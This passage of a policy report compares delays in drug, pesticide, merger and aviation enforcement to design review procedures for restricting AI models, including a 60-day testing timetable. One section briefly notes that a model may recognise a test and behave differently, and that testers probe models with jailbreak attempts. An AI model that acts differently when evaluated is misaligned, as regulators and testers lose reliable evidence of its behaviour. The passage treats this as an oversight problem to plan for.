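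The reform also addresses the wait for confirmatory trial results, by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Makena's results came eight years after approval, more than three times as long as the withdrawal took.

The FDA first used the new procedure to withdraw approval of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma (FDA, *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto*, 2024). It had approved the drug in February 2021, and the results of the confirmatory trial came only ten weeks later. The trial missed its main goal, and patients on Pepaxto lived about five months less at the median than those on the comparison drug, although that difference could have been due to chance. The maker, Oncopeptides, reclassified 29 patients and argued that the trial had succeeded. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal on 7 July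 2023, and the agency withdrew the approval on 23 February 2024.

That is seven and a half months, compared with 30 for Makena, but much of the difference comes from counting from the formal proposal. Pepaxto's expert committee met in September 2022, before the proposal, while Makena's met two years after it. Counted from the committee's vote, withdrawal took 17 months for Pepaxto and five and a half for Makena. A fairer comparison starts when the results of each drug's failed trial came out, which gives about 33 months for Pepaxto and at least 39 for Makena.

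Pepaxto was also an easier test of the procedure. Oncopeptides had stopped selling it in the United States in October 2021, at the FDA's request (Managed Healthcare Executive, *FDA Withdraws Approval of Pepaxto in Multiple Myeloma*). The company therefore had no sales there to protect by delaying, and the FDA had less reason to hurry. Peter Marks, the official who decided the appeal, called the new process more streamlined (Pink Sheet, *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*), but it remains untested against a maker that is still selling its drug.

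Draft FDA guidance from December 2024 would have the committee always meet before the FDA proposes withdrawal, as it did for Pepaxto, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*. This brings the scientific argument forward, but it also moves part of the delay to the period before the proposal, which nobody counts. An AI law that copied the written appeal would need time limits that start when the regulator receives the bad test result.

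### Chlorpyrifos, a ban that came late and went too far

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that farmers used on many food crops. US law sets a limit, called a tolerance, on how much of a pesticide may remain on food, and farmers cannot use a pesticide on a food crop without a tolerance. In 2007, two environmental groups asked EPA to revoke every tolerance for chlorpyrifos. EPA refused in March 2017, under a court-ordered deadline.

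In 2021, the Ninth Circuit told EPA to either revoke the tolerances or modify them, and gave it little time. EPA revoked all of them that August. Growers of sugar beet and other crops then sued in a different appeal court, the Eighth Circuit. On 2 November 2023, that court cancelled the revocation. According to Justia's *RRVSG Assoc. v. Michael Regan* (2023), EPA had acted as if it had no choice and dismissed modification because time was short. The Eighth Circuit held that EPA could have banned some uses and kept those that met the safety standard.

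| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Petition to EPA's refusal | 2007 to March 2017 | More than nine years |
| Refusal to the Ninth Circuit's order | March 2017 to 2021 | About four years |
| Ban to the growers' court filing | August 2021 to 28 February 2022 | 6 months |
| Filing to the Eighth Circuit's ruling | 28 February 2022 to 2 November 2023 | 20 months |
| Ruling to the formal order putting it into effect | 2 November to 28 December 2023 | 8 weeks |

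If some uses of chlorpyrifos were safe, the ban wrongly restricted them for two growing seasons. If others were unsafe, people were exposed to their risks for the fourteen years before the ban, and again after the court cancelled it. According to Food Safety News' *EPA rush job means the pesticide chlorpyrifos will be back* (2023), farmers could use the pesticide again in 2024. The court sent the matter back to EPA, which still had to decide which uses met the standard.

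EPA had to judge the safety of a pesticide crop by crop, and a deadline too short for that work may lead to a blanket decision that the next court overturns. Similarly, if a court gave an AI regulator two months to decide about a whole class of models, the regulator might ban all of them because it had no time to assess each one. The judge could ask for an interim decision on the most dangerous uses first and allow more time for the rest.

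The two sides also chose different courts. Federal appeals courts do not bind one another, so an agency can obey one and lose in another. Campaigners who want a stricter AI rule and developers who want a looser one could also sue in different courts unless Congress sent all challenges to a single court.

### Illumina and Grail

Illumina, an American company that makes gene-sequencing machines, bought Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests, for $7.1 billion. The deal was too small in Europe to require review by the European Commission or any national authority. France nevertheless asked the Commission to examine it, and five other countries joined the request. The Commission accepted on 19 April 2021, according to the French competition regulator (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024). Illumina completed the purchase while the review was pending, and the Commission then ordered the two firms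 to operate separately and later to undo the merger.

Illumina challenged the Commission's power to review the deal. The EU's General Court took 15 months to reject the challenge, in July 2022, and the appeal took another 26 months. On 3 September 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission may not accept requests to review a deal from national authorities that have no power to review it themselves (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024). Illumina had already given up Grail that June. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls the judgment a "somewhat pyrrhic victory" (*Illumina/Grail*).

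If the Court of Justice had taken only as long as the General Court, it would have ruled in October 2023, eight months before the separation, and the earlier ruling could have changed what happened to the company.

The firms' loss is hard to measure. The $7.1 billion is the purchase price, and Grail was still worth something when Illumina gave it up. Illumina also took a risk by closing the deal early. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission separately ordered it to sell Grail, so a timely win in Europe might not have saved the merger.

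The judgment cancelled the Commission's decisions but awarded no damages, which would require a separate claim. EU law allows damages only for a sufficiently serious breach, and the Commission could point out that the General Court had agreed with its reading of the law. An AI developer that won on a disputed question of jurisdiction would face the same difficulty, so it could not count on compensation for a wrongful restriction.

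The Court of Justice ruled only on who had the power to act, not on whether the merger would have harmed companies developing rival cancer tests. The restriction was therefore unlawful, but it might still have protected competition.

### How much of the delay came from the courts

Faster courts would have made no difference to either medicine.

| Dispute | Time inside the agency | Time in court | Who mainly bore the delay |
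|---|---|---|---|
| Baytril, 2000–2005 | 58 months | None | People who caught resistant infections |
| Makena, 2020–2023 | 30 months | None | Patients given a drug with no confirmed benefit |
| Chlorpyrifos, petition to refusal | More than nine years | Suits to make EPA decide, over the same period | People exposed to unsafe uses |
| Chlorpyrifos, refusal to Ninth Circuit order | About four years, shared between EPA and the court | | People exposed to unsafe uses |
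| Chlorpyrifos, ban to cancellation | 6 months | 22 months | Growers with safe uses |
| Illumina/Grail, 2021–2024 | Review ran alongside the lawsuit | 40 months | The two firms |

Halving the time that every court took would have saved the growers about 11 months and Illumina about 20, but it would not have helped the people who caught resistant infections. Halving the time that the FDA took would have removed Baytril from farms more than two years earlier and Makena from clinics 15 months earlier. In these disputes, agency delay mostly hurt the public, while court delay mostly hurt the companies under restriction. An AI law that only sped up the courts might therefore help developers more than the people the restriction protects.

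Four cases are too few to establish that as a general pattern, and some others contradict it. Clearview, the facial recognition company, benefited from slow British tribunals because its appeal suspended the order against it. Delay helps the side that the interim rule favours, whichever body is slow. That was the maker in the medicine cases, from the day of the proposal, and the Commission in the merger case.

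Agency delay and court delay are also harder to separate than the table suggests. An agency that expects a lawsuit has reason to hold a full hearing and answer every objection, since a court may cancel a decision with a gap in its reasoning. In the Baytril decision, the commissioner spent pages on rules of evidence and a data quality statute that he thought did not apply, though nobody ended up suing. He probably spent some of the 16 months between the judge's decision and his own preparing for a lawsuit. If judges forgave minor errors more readily, agencies might finish sooner, but these records don't show how much sooner.

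The 2017 deadline for the chlorpyrifos petition also shortened one of the agency delays, so making it harder to sue a slow agency could lengthen disputes.

### How an AI model differs from a drug

Makena was the same substance when the FDA withdrew it in 2023 as when its trial failed in 2019, so the trial evidence still applied throughout the dispute. But an AI developer may replace a model several times in 30 months, and some models would be replaced even within the seven and a half months of the Pepaxto procedure. The regulator would therefore need a procedure that applies its findings to a successor model unless the developer shows that the new model behaves differently.

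When a regulator stops sales of a drug, the doses already sold run out or the maker recalls them. The effect of a similar order on an AI model depends on how the developer released it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can cut off access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, faster than any drug company could recall a drug from pharmacies. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a withdrawal order stops official distribution but leaves existing copies in use.

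A 30-month delay therefore leaves the public exposed to a dangerous hosted model for that long, but the final order ends most of the danger. If the weights have been published, most of the protection a restriction offers may be lost in the first days, and a quick procedure afterwards recovers little. A regulator worried about published weights would need to act before release, when there is no product to withdraw and the dispute is over permission.

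Baytril shows that even a successful withdrawal may not undo the harm. Price, Lackey and colleagues (2007), in *The Persistence of Fluoroquinolone-Resistant Campylobacter in Poultry Production*, tested supermarket chicken from two large producers that said they had stopped using fluoroquinolones, the class of drugs that includes Baytril, in 2002. In samples bought in 2004 and 2006, the bacteria were still more likely to be resistant than those on chicken from producers that used no antibiotics, as Spivey (2007) reports in *Resisting Arrest*. Similarly, a password stolen or an attack method published with an AI model's help could remain usable after the model is withdrawn.

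The FDA and EPA also started with more information than most AI regulators would have. Drug makers had to apply for approval, so the FDA held their trial data before any dispute began, and it could count infections in laboratory reports. Most AI developers don't need approval before release, so collecting evidence could add a stage to enforcement that neither medicine case had.

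## Emergency orders with a fixed deadline for review

Baytril stayed on farms for almost five years because the FDA had to offer a hearing before it could withdraw the drug. American aviation law allows the restriction to come before the review. The regulator can ground a pilot, an airline or a type of aircraft at once, and a separate agency then has 60 days to decide whether the order was justified. This prevents unsafe operation during the review and limits how long a mistaken order can last.

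### How an aviation emergency order works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificates that pilots, mechanics, airlines and repair stations need to work, and it also certifies aircraft designs and factories. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the emergency procedure covers design and factory certificates too, so the FAA can use it to stop a product as well as a person.

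Under 49 U.S.C. 44709, the FAA may suspend or revoke a certificate if it decides that air safety and the public interest require it. Normally the FAA must first tell the holder the charges and let them respond, and an appeal puts the order on hold. Neither rule applies if the FAA advises the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, that safety requires the order to take effect immediately. The order then stays in force throughout the appeal unless the NTSB finds that no emergency exists.

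The table shows the latest date for each step under the Board's rules in the eCFR, assuming the holder contests the emergency on the last possible day.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The holder receives the order and must stop using the certificate |
| 2 | The holder contests the emergency, which also counts as an appeal against the order |
| 4 | The FAA replies |
| 7 | A judge rules on the emergency |
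| 10 | The FAA files its formal complaint |
| 15 | The holder answers it |
| 32 | A judge holds the hearing and announces a decision at the end |
| 34 | The losing side gives notice of appeal to the full Board |
| 39 | It files its written argument |
| 46 | The other side replies |
| 62 | The Board decides the case |

For the day-7 ruling, the judge holds no hearing, assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true, and decides only whether safety would probably suffer if the holder kept working during the appeal. Both sides may submit documents on that point. Neither can appeal the ruling to the Board, which explained in 2003 that a second layer of review would hardly fit into five days (GovInfo).

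At the later hearing, the judge takes evidence from both sides and need not accept the FAA's version of the facts. Whoever loses before the Board has 60 days to go to court, usually a federal appeals court. The court must accept the Board's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, so it mostly decides questions of law.

A holder who needs more time can give up the fast timetable. But if the judge has suspended the order, the holder also needs the FAA's consent, because the holder now benefits from delay. An AI law could easily copy this rule, which would let a restricted developer take longer to prepare but stop a developer whose model is back on sale from slowing the case without the regulator's consent.

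### The Board's record

The best figures on how these orders end are decades old. *Aviation Safety* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, tracked 3,742 emergency orders in cases that the FAA closed between fiscal years 1990 and 1997. Of these orders, 52 (1.4%) were reversed, and the FAA dropped another 170 (4.5%). About 78% ended in a suspension or revocation.

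The total used to calculate the 1.4% includes holders who never appealed, so the figure is not the success rate on appeal. It also leaves out orders that were partly wrong. Of 2,311 emergency revocations, 322 ended as suspensions, so about one in seven of these holders received a lighter penalty than the FAA first imposed.

Companies may have had somewhat more success than individuals in contesting emergency revocations. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) counted 52 emergency revocations of air taxi and commuter airline certificates between January 1987 and May 1991. Five of these, about 10%, were later overturned or reduced. These companies are a closer comparison to AI developers than individual pilots are, but none was a major airline with a large legal team.

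People who challenge an FAA emergency order rarely win the early ruling on whether there is an emergency. Congress created that step in April 2000, after the FAA had grounded the aerobatic pilot Bob Hoover. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* found that none of the first 24 challengers won a suspension. Six failed on procedural grounds and 18 on the substance. Asked when he could grant one, the chief judge said it "would be hard to think of any". In 2025, the NTSB received nine such petitions and granted one, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

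It is harder to tell how often the Board meets its deadlines, because its yearly figures for emergency cases count appeals and hearings but omit decision times. NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* lists 90 emergency appeals filed in fiscal 2025 and 106 closed, so no backlog was growing. But the judges held only 13 emergency hearings, and 39 certificate holders waived the fast timetable. If those waivers came mainly from that year's appeals, over 40% of grounded people and companies preferred more time to a quick answer. Sixty days may therefore feel short even in a dispute over one pilot's logbook, which is much simpler than one over an AI model.

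The statute sets no penalty for a missed deadline. On 30 January 2026, with federal funding about to lapse, the NTSB (2026) warned that its judges would have to stop work and postpone all hearings, including emergency ones. The notice did not suspend the orders under appeal, so the certificate holders would presumably have stayed grounded until the government reopened.

The review deadline also doesn't cover the slowest step, which is the FAA's investigation before it issues an order. In half of the cases in the 1998 study, the FAA issued the order more than 132 days after learning of the violation, and it acted within 30 days in only 11%. Certificate holders could keep flying or repairing aircraft in the meantime. If a 60-day review follows 132 days of investigation, the deadline covers less than a third of the total time.

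### Nuclear plants, mines and pesticides

Other American regulators can also act first and hold the hearing later, but they give the company different protections.

| Order | Trigger | Proof needed | Review clock | If review is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation certificate | The FAA finds an emergency in which safety requires immediate effect | For the early ruling, the FAA's own allegations; at the hearing, a preponderance of the evidence | 5 days on the emergency, 60 days on the case | No stated consequence; the order stays |
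| Nuclear licence | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that a violation was wilful | "Adequate evidence", which means more than suspicion | Staff answer a challenge in 5 days; the hearing officer must rule "expeditiously" | No fixed deadline; the order stays |
| Mine withdrawal | An inspector finds a danger likely to kill or seriously injure someone before the operator can fix it | The inspector's reasonable judgment on the spot; a preponderance at the hearing | The operator has 30 days to apply; a review commission must offer a hearing "forthwith" | The order stays until an inspector finds that the danger is gone |
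| Pesticide suspension | EPA finds an imminent hazard and no time for a prior hearing | A substantial likelihood of serious harm before an ordinary suspension hearing could finish | The maker has 5 days to ask for a hearing, which must start within 5 more | No stated consequence, but the order expires if EPA does not start cancellation within 90 days |

The nuclear rules favour the restriction most strongly. The hearing officer cannot suspend the order while considering a challenge to its immediate effect. If the officer rules that the order should not have taken effect immediately, that ruling has no force until the commissioners have reviewed it. In 1987, the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and it stayed shut for about two years.

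Mining law is less strict in practice, although neither the review commission nor a court may grant temporary relief. Once the operator fixes the roof or clears the gas, the inspector must end the order. An AI order could work the same way if it stated what would end it, such as a patch that blocks a named jailbreak in a set number of tests.

In August 2024, EPA issued its first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years, against DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions. EPA had asked for a thyroid study in 2013, and the maker, AMVAC, delivered it in August 2022. The study showed harm to the thyroid in fetuses at doses that did not affect their mothers. Within weeks of the order, AMVAC said it would give up its remaining registrations, and EPA cancelled them that October, so no judge examined EPA's claim of an emergency.

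DCPA remained on sale for two years after EPA received the study and more than ten years after EPA requested it. EPA ended the dispute quickly by using an emergency power, but that power did not force the company to submit its evidence or the agency to review it. An AI law would need separate deadlines for submission and review.

The pesticide statute also sets deadlines for only parts of the hearing. The hearing officer has ten days after the evidence closes to recommend a decision, and the head of EPA then has seven days to make it, but nothing limits how long the parties may take to present evidence. In a 1979 case about another weedkiller, a federal judge assumed that a supposedly expedited hearing would last three or four months.

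Federal law on hazardous cargo handles missed deadlines best. Under rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, a transport official must decide a challenge to an emergency order within 30 days if the challenger has not asked for a formal hearing. If the review is unfinished by then, the order lapses unless the government states in writing that the imminent hazard still exists. The regulator therefore has a reason to decide on time, but it can keep a necessary order in force by taking responsibility for it in writing.

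The Constitution probably allows this kind of procedure. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the immediate suspension of a bank president under a statute that allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and the decision. A 60-day deadline for an AI order is shorter, though a developer could argue that a two-month wait would harm it far more than it would harm a banker.

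### One short window in one court

A deadline for the tribunal does not help much if anyone can file a new lawsuit years later, so Congress sometimes requires challenges to general rules to be filed in one court within a short period. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, a company has 60 days from publication to challenge a national air rule, and it must do so in the D.C. Circuit. If it misses the 60-day deadline and EPA later tries to enforce the rule against it, it cannot argue that the rule is invalid.

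Requiring all challenges to be filed directly in one appeals court within a fixed window would have avoided the conflict between two appeals courts over chlorpyrifos. It also bypasses the trial court, which usually saves a round of appeal. But the filing window doesn't limit how long the court takes to rule. The D.C. Circuit took about three years to rule on EPA's interstate air pollution rule.

A single court can move quickly when an emergency requires it. In November 2021, the workplace safety agency OSHA told large employers to require Covid vaccination or testing. Opponents and supporters filed more than 30 petitions in appeals courts. Under an existing federal law, a lottery assigned them all to one court, the Sixth Circuit. That court let the rule proceed in December, and the Supreme Court blocked it on 13 January 2022, ten weeks after OSHA had published it. Without the lottery, a dozen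 courts might have ruled differently from one another in that time.

Two Supreme Court rulings have made such filing windows less secure. *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024) concerned a 2011 Federal Reserve rule that limited the fees banks could charge shops for debit card payments. Two trade associations sued ten years later. When the government objected that the general six-year limit had run out, they added Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that had opened in 2018, as a plaintiff. The Court held by six votes to three that the six years begin when a rule first injures the particular plaintiff. In August 2025, the trial judge found the 2011 rule unlawful.

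If a federal agency regulated AI under an old statute with no deadline of its own for legal challenges, a trade group that had missed the six-year limit could recruit a start-up to challenge the rule. Congress can prevent this by setting a deadline that runs from the agency's action, because the Court treated such deadlines differently. A 60-day limit starting on publication would still bar challenges from companies that entered the market later.

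*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) affects statutes that set a deadline for challenging an agency's orders. A chiropractic practice sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unwanted advertising faxes. During the case, the FCC decided that the law on junk faxes did not cover those received through an online service. Only the appeals courts had the power to cancel that decision, and challenges had to be filed within 60 days. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could still interpret the law independently when deciding whether McKesson had broken it.

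The FCC's reading had favoured the defendant, so the ruling helps people who want stricter rules as well as companies that want looser ones. Suppose an AI regulator decides that publishing a model's weights does not count as "deployment", and nobody challenges this within 60 days. Someone harmed by the model could still persuade a judge in a later suit that it does. A developer could challenge a strict reading in the same way. The meaning of "deployment" would then vary from one trial court to another until a higher court settled it.

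Congress can avoid this too by expressly barring such arguments in enforcement cases, as the Clean Air Act does. The bar is harsh on a company that did not exist during the window for challenges. The Act partly addresses this by allowing a new petition within 60 days after a new ground for challenge arises. For AI, this exception might leave the bar with little effect, since almost every new model could count as a new ground. A statute could limit the exception to evidence that would probably have changed the agency's decision.

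Neither ruling has much effect on an order against a single developer, because that developer knows at once that it has been restricted and has strong reason to sue immediately.

### Objections to fast review

Critics of the aviation procedure say the early ruling is so shallow that it hardly counts as review. AVweb describes a flight dispatcher named Baird who sent the FAA certified proof of her training and heard nothing for five months, until an emergency order suspended her certificate. The chief judge called this "quite dismaying" but upheld the order because he had to assume the FAA was right about her qualifications.

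Pilots' and business aviation groups objected to the assumption that the FAA's facts are true, in comments summarised in NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012). One group proposed presuming those facts true only until the certificate holder produced evidence against them. A transport union wanted the FAA to show a substantial likelihood of winning, as a party seeking a preliminary injunction must. The FAA replied that the Board has no time for preliminary fact-finding in emergency cases (NTSB, 2012). The Board kept the assumption but let judges consider evidence about whether the matter was urgent.

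The later hearing is a better answer to the criticism, because holders do win there. In a case described by the law firm Shackelford, a judge threw out an emergency order revoking the certificate of an airline pilot accused of refusing a drug test, and the Board agreed. In another, recounted by the appeals judge Bea, a pilot won at the hearing but lost before the Board and had to go to court. A quick ruling that defers to the regulator seems tolerable if a full hearing follows within weeks, but much less so if that hearing is delayed.

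In AI cases, the tribunal would also need members who can follow the technical dispute. The NRC's licensing boards usually have three members, one trained in law and two with scientific or technical expertise. A similar panel could question both sides' testers directly and would need less time to learn the subject. But most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, invested in one or campaigned against one. The law would have to define conflicts of interest and require a list of cleared members to be ready before the first order.

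A developer also cannot rebut evidence it has not seen. Since 2012, the FAA has had to give the certificate holder the releasable part of its investigation report, and the judge must dismiss the case if the FAA fails to do so without good cause. But the FAA can withhold internal memos, confidential sources and security information (NTSB). An AI regulator would probably often withhold security information, since the danger may be a specific way to build a weapon. The tribunal could let cleared lawyers and experts see the full evidence on the developer's behalf, and require the regulator to give the company at least a summary detailed enough to answer. If the regulator cannot safely provide even a summary, the tribunal should probably give the evidence less weight.

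The best-supported objection to emergency orders is that agencies overuse them. In 1990, the FAA decided that it should normally revoke a certificate at once if the holder seemed unqualified. Emergency revocations rose from 184 that year to between 264 and 382 a year afterwards. Use also varied by region. In fiscal 1990 to 1997, 38% of certificate cases in the FAA's Southwest region began with emergency orders, compared with 14% in the South, a gap that GAO attributed partly to differences in enforcement practice.

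*The FAA is Declaring Emergencies to Get Priority Handling from the NTSB*, by a lawyer at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, argues that the agency also declares emergencies to save cases it investigated too slowly. A six-month limit normally bars old complaints, but not when the FAA alleges that the certificate holder is unqualified. In one early case, the FAA revoked a pilot's certificate about 17 months after the last alleged violation. The chief judge accepted this, reasoning that "emergency" can mean serious as well as urgent.

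The FAA replies that an old violation can reveal a current danger, as when a pilot who has returned to flying turns out to have hidden several drunk-driving convictions. GAO could not determine which side was right without reviewing individual cases. For AI, a statute could require the regulator to issue an emergency order within, say, 30 days of receiving the evidence, or explain what had changed since. Under that limit, about nine in ten of the FAA's emergency orders would have needed an explanation.

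The threat of an order can also make a company comply without any review. Some small airlines and repair stations stopped operating voluntarily when the FAA told them an emergency revocation was likely, and private lawyers told GAO that this might let the agency avoid a hearing. OpenAI likewise accepted the Italian regulator's terms within weeks of the 2023 block on ChatGPT. A tribunal can correct only the orders that reach it, so requiring regulators to publish such agreements would at least show how often they use the threat.

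Compensating developers for mistaken orders would give regulators a reason to be careful. Aviation judges can make the FAA pay the legal fees of some certificate holders who win, but not their lost income. Suppose a two-month suspension costs an AI developer $300 million a month, and 6% of orders prove wrong, about the share of FAA orders that ended in reversal or no action. The expected payment is $36 million per order, but a single mistake would cost the regulator $600 million, which could deter it from issuing a necessary order. Congress faced this problem with pesticides. EPA once had to pay manufacturers for stocks of products it had suspended and cancelled, and Congress ended automatic payments to them in 1988. Capping payments, or paying only when an order lacked a reasonable basis, would keep some of the incentive at a tolerable cost.

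Automatic expiry takes fewer resources and protects a developer even if the tribunal is slow. But a 60-day order could lapse during a government shutdown before anybody had examined the model. The hazardous-cargo rule prevents this by keeping an order in force after a written finding that the danger continues, provided somebody is at work to sign it. The clock would also have to stop during any delay by the developer, as with a court's deadline for a remand.

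### Testing a model in 60 days

An AI tribunal would have to produce much of its own evidence. An aviation hearing relies mainly on existing records and witnesses, but the main question in a dispute like the one over Fable 5 is what a model will do when somebody attacks its safeguards. The two sides may have run different tests on different versions of the model.

On the first day, the tribunal would need a frozen copy of the exact model covered by the order. Testers would need a version without its usual refusals, to measure what the model can do, and the released version with every safeguard in place, to measure what users can get out of it. Because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, they would also need its written reasoning, and records of real use to compare with the test results. The law would have to grant this access in advance, since an argument about trade secrets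 could easily use up the 60 days.

The order must also ask a question that testing can answer, such as whether a particular technique makes the released model give working instructions for an attack that it would otherwise refuse, and whether other public models give them anyway. That question would cover Anthropic's main objections in June. Asking only whether the model is dangerous would not meet this requirement.

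Some of these questions can be answered with a few days of computing. If testers make n independent attempts to break a safeguard and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 1% after 300 failed attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts in a day. But real attackers learn from each failure, so their attempts are not independent, and the calculation covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

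Skilled testers are harder to find at short notice. A tribunal with four weeks would need about 19 people working full time to repeat 3,000 hours of the outside testing that Fable 5 had before its release. It would have to keep them under contract, with security clearances and computing power ready. They should not be people who tested the model before release, because a finding against the model would also be a finding against their own work. That could rule out government testers who had helped the developer.

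Trials with human volunteers will rarely fit within the review deadline. To test whether a model helps novices carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, researchers compare novices who have the model with novices who do not. If 20% succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, the researchers need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting and supervising 160 people in a laboratory would probably take longer than the whole case, so the tribunal would have to rely on written tests and earlier trials of similar models, which are weaker evidence.

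The aviation timetable would need changing as well, because a hearing on day 32 leaves testers about three weeks. A single expert panel, with no second layer of appeal inside the agency, could hold the hearing on about day 45:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | The developer provides access; the panel fixes the questions and the pass marks |
| 6–33 | Testers for the panel run the tests, and both sides watch and may propose attacks |
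| 34–44 | The testers report, and each side replies in writing |
| 45–47 | The panel questions the testers and both sides' experts |
| 48–60 | The panel writes its decision |

The panel should fix the pass marks before anyone sees a result, since the losing side would otherwise argue about them afterwards. Even then, the results may not settle the case. For example, METR estimated one model's time horizon at 12 hours, but a legal limit of 24 hours would have fallen well inside the margin of error. Testers can also prove that a dangerous capability exists by extracting it, but if they fail, someone with more time might still succeed.

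The statute has to specify what happens if the review is inconclusive. If the regulator bears the burden of proof, the order ends on day 60 and the model goes back on sale without anyone knowing whether it is safe. If the developer bears it, the model could stay off the market because nobody can prove that a model poses no danger. A compromise would end the ban but keep narrower limits for a fixed time, such as restricting access to identified customers, while testing continues.

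## What AI laws and proposals say about appeals

A fixed deadline for review helps only if a statute lets someone stop an AI model. The European Union's AI Act does, but California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models do not. The closest thing to such a statute in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with the support of Democrat Lori Trahan.

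| Text | Who may restrict | Does the restriction bind at once? | Who reviews it, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 81 | A national authority | Yes, in that country, once the company has failed to fix the fault | Other governments and the Commission object within 3 months; the Commission decides within 6. National courts have no deadline |
| EU AI Act, Articles 93 and 101 | The European Commission | The Commission makes a "request" and can fine a company that ignores it | The EU courts, with no deadline |
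| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | No restriction on release | Ordinary courts, if the state sues for penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Secretary of Commerce | Yes, for 45 or 90 days | An expedited hearing, then two federal courts; the sponsor's summary gives no deadline for any of them |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, separately from the general-purpose models that many systems are built on. The powers described here have applied since 2 August 2026.

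National authorities enforce the EU AI Act for most systems. Under Article 79, an authority that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaches the Act, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not, the authority can ban the system in its own country, and must then notify the Commission and the other member states.

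Those governments and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. If somebody objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to decide within six months of the notification. For practices that the Act prohibits, the limits are 30 days to object and 60 days to decide. If an authority gave a company three weeks to comply and then banned its system, and somebody objected, the Commission's decision would be due in about week 29, or week 12 for a prohibited practice.

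The EU AI Act's deadlines are for settling disagreements between governments over a national ban. The company cannot lodge an objection, although the Commission has to consult it once someone else has. The company can challenge the ban in a national court, which applies national law on whether to suspend it and has no deadline to rule. If no government objects, the ban extends across the EU after three months, even if the national court has not yet held a hearing. The Act also sets no consequence if the Commission misses its own deadline, so the ban presumably stays in place.

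The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, moves the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An Article 79 ban requires a breach of the Act, so the delay leaves national authorities with less to enforce. Until then, most bans will probably concern prohibited practices, which have the shorter deadlines.

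Under the EU AI Act, only the European Commission can act against a general-purpose model. Article 93 lets it request that the provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gives the Commission no further step for taking the model down. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could keep selling, risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion, and argue in court that the request was unlawful or was never binding.

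The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, which amounts to an appeal on the merits, but they would normally review the request itself only for legality. The developer would therefore get its fullest hearing on the size of the fine, which matters least for safety. Filing an appeal suspends neither the fine nor the request. The General Court took 15 months to decide Illumina's challenge to the Commission's jurisdiction, in a case that required no testing.

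### State laws without a power to stop a release

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. If a developer fails to do so, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let any official order a developer to hold back or withdraw a model.

New York came closer to that power with the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. The bill would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

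Under either law, a model stays on sale whatever happens in court, so neither law can lead to a long fight over whether to withdraw it. Developers run almost no risk of being wrongly restricted, and the public bears any danger the model poses. For a model that earns $300 million a month, a $1 million penalty is about two and a half hours' revenue. To stop a release, a state would have to ask a judge for an injunction under an older law, as California has done against OpenAI.

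### The FRONTIER Act

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two kinds of emergency order. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination by the Secretary of Commerce and expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding. Either can cover a model that the developer is still building or uses only internally. Each must state its basis and the conditions that would end it. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

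The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. After that, the developer can sue only in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and can appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

Without deadlines for those steps, the expiry dates would protect a developer more reliably than the courts would. If a developer sued on the day of a final order and the two courts moved as fast as they did in xAI's Minnesota case, the developer would have both interim rulings after 67 days, with 23 days of the order left. If the D.C. Circuit took as long as it did over Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts, the order would lapse before the court ruled.

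Winning the case might still help the developer, because US courts make an exception to mootness for short disputes that are likely to recur, and a ruling on one order would constrain the next. But a Secretary determined to keep a model off the market could issue one 90-day order after another, and the developer would have to challenge each. Congress could prevent this by barring any renewal until the hearing officer has ruled, unless the developer caused the delay.

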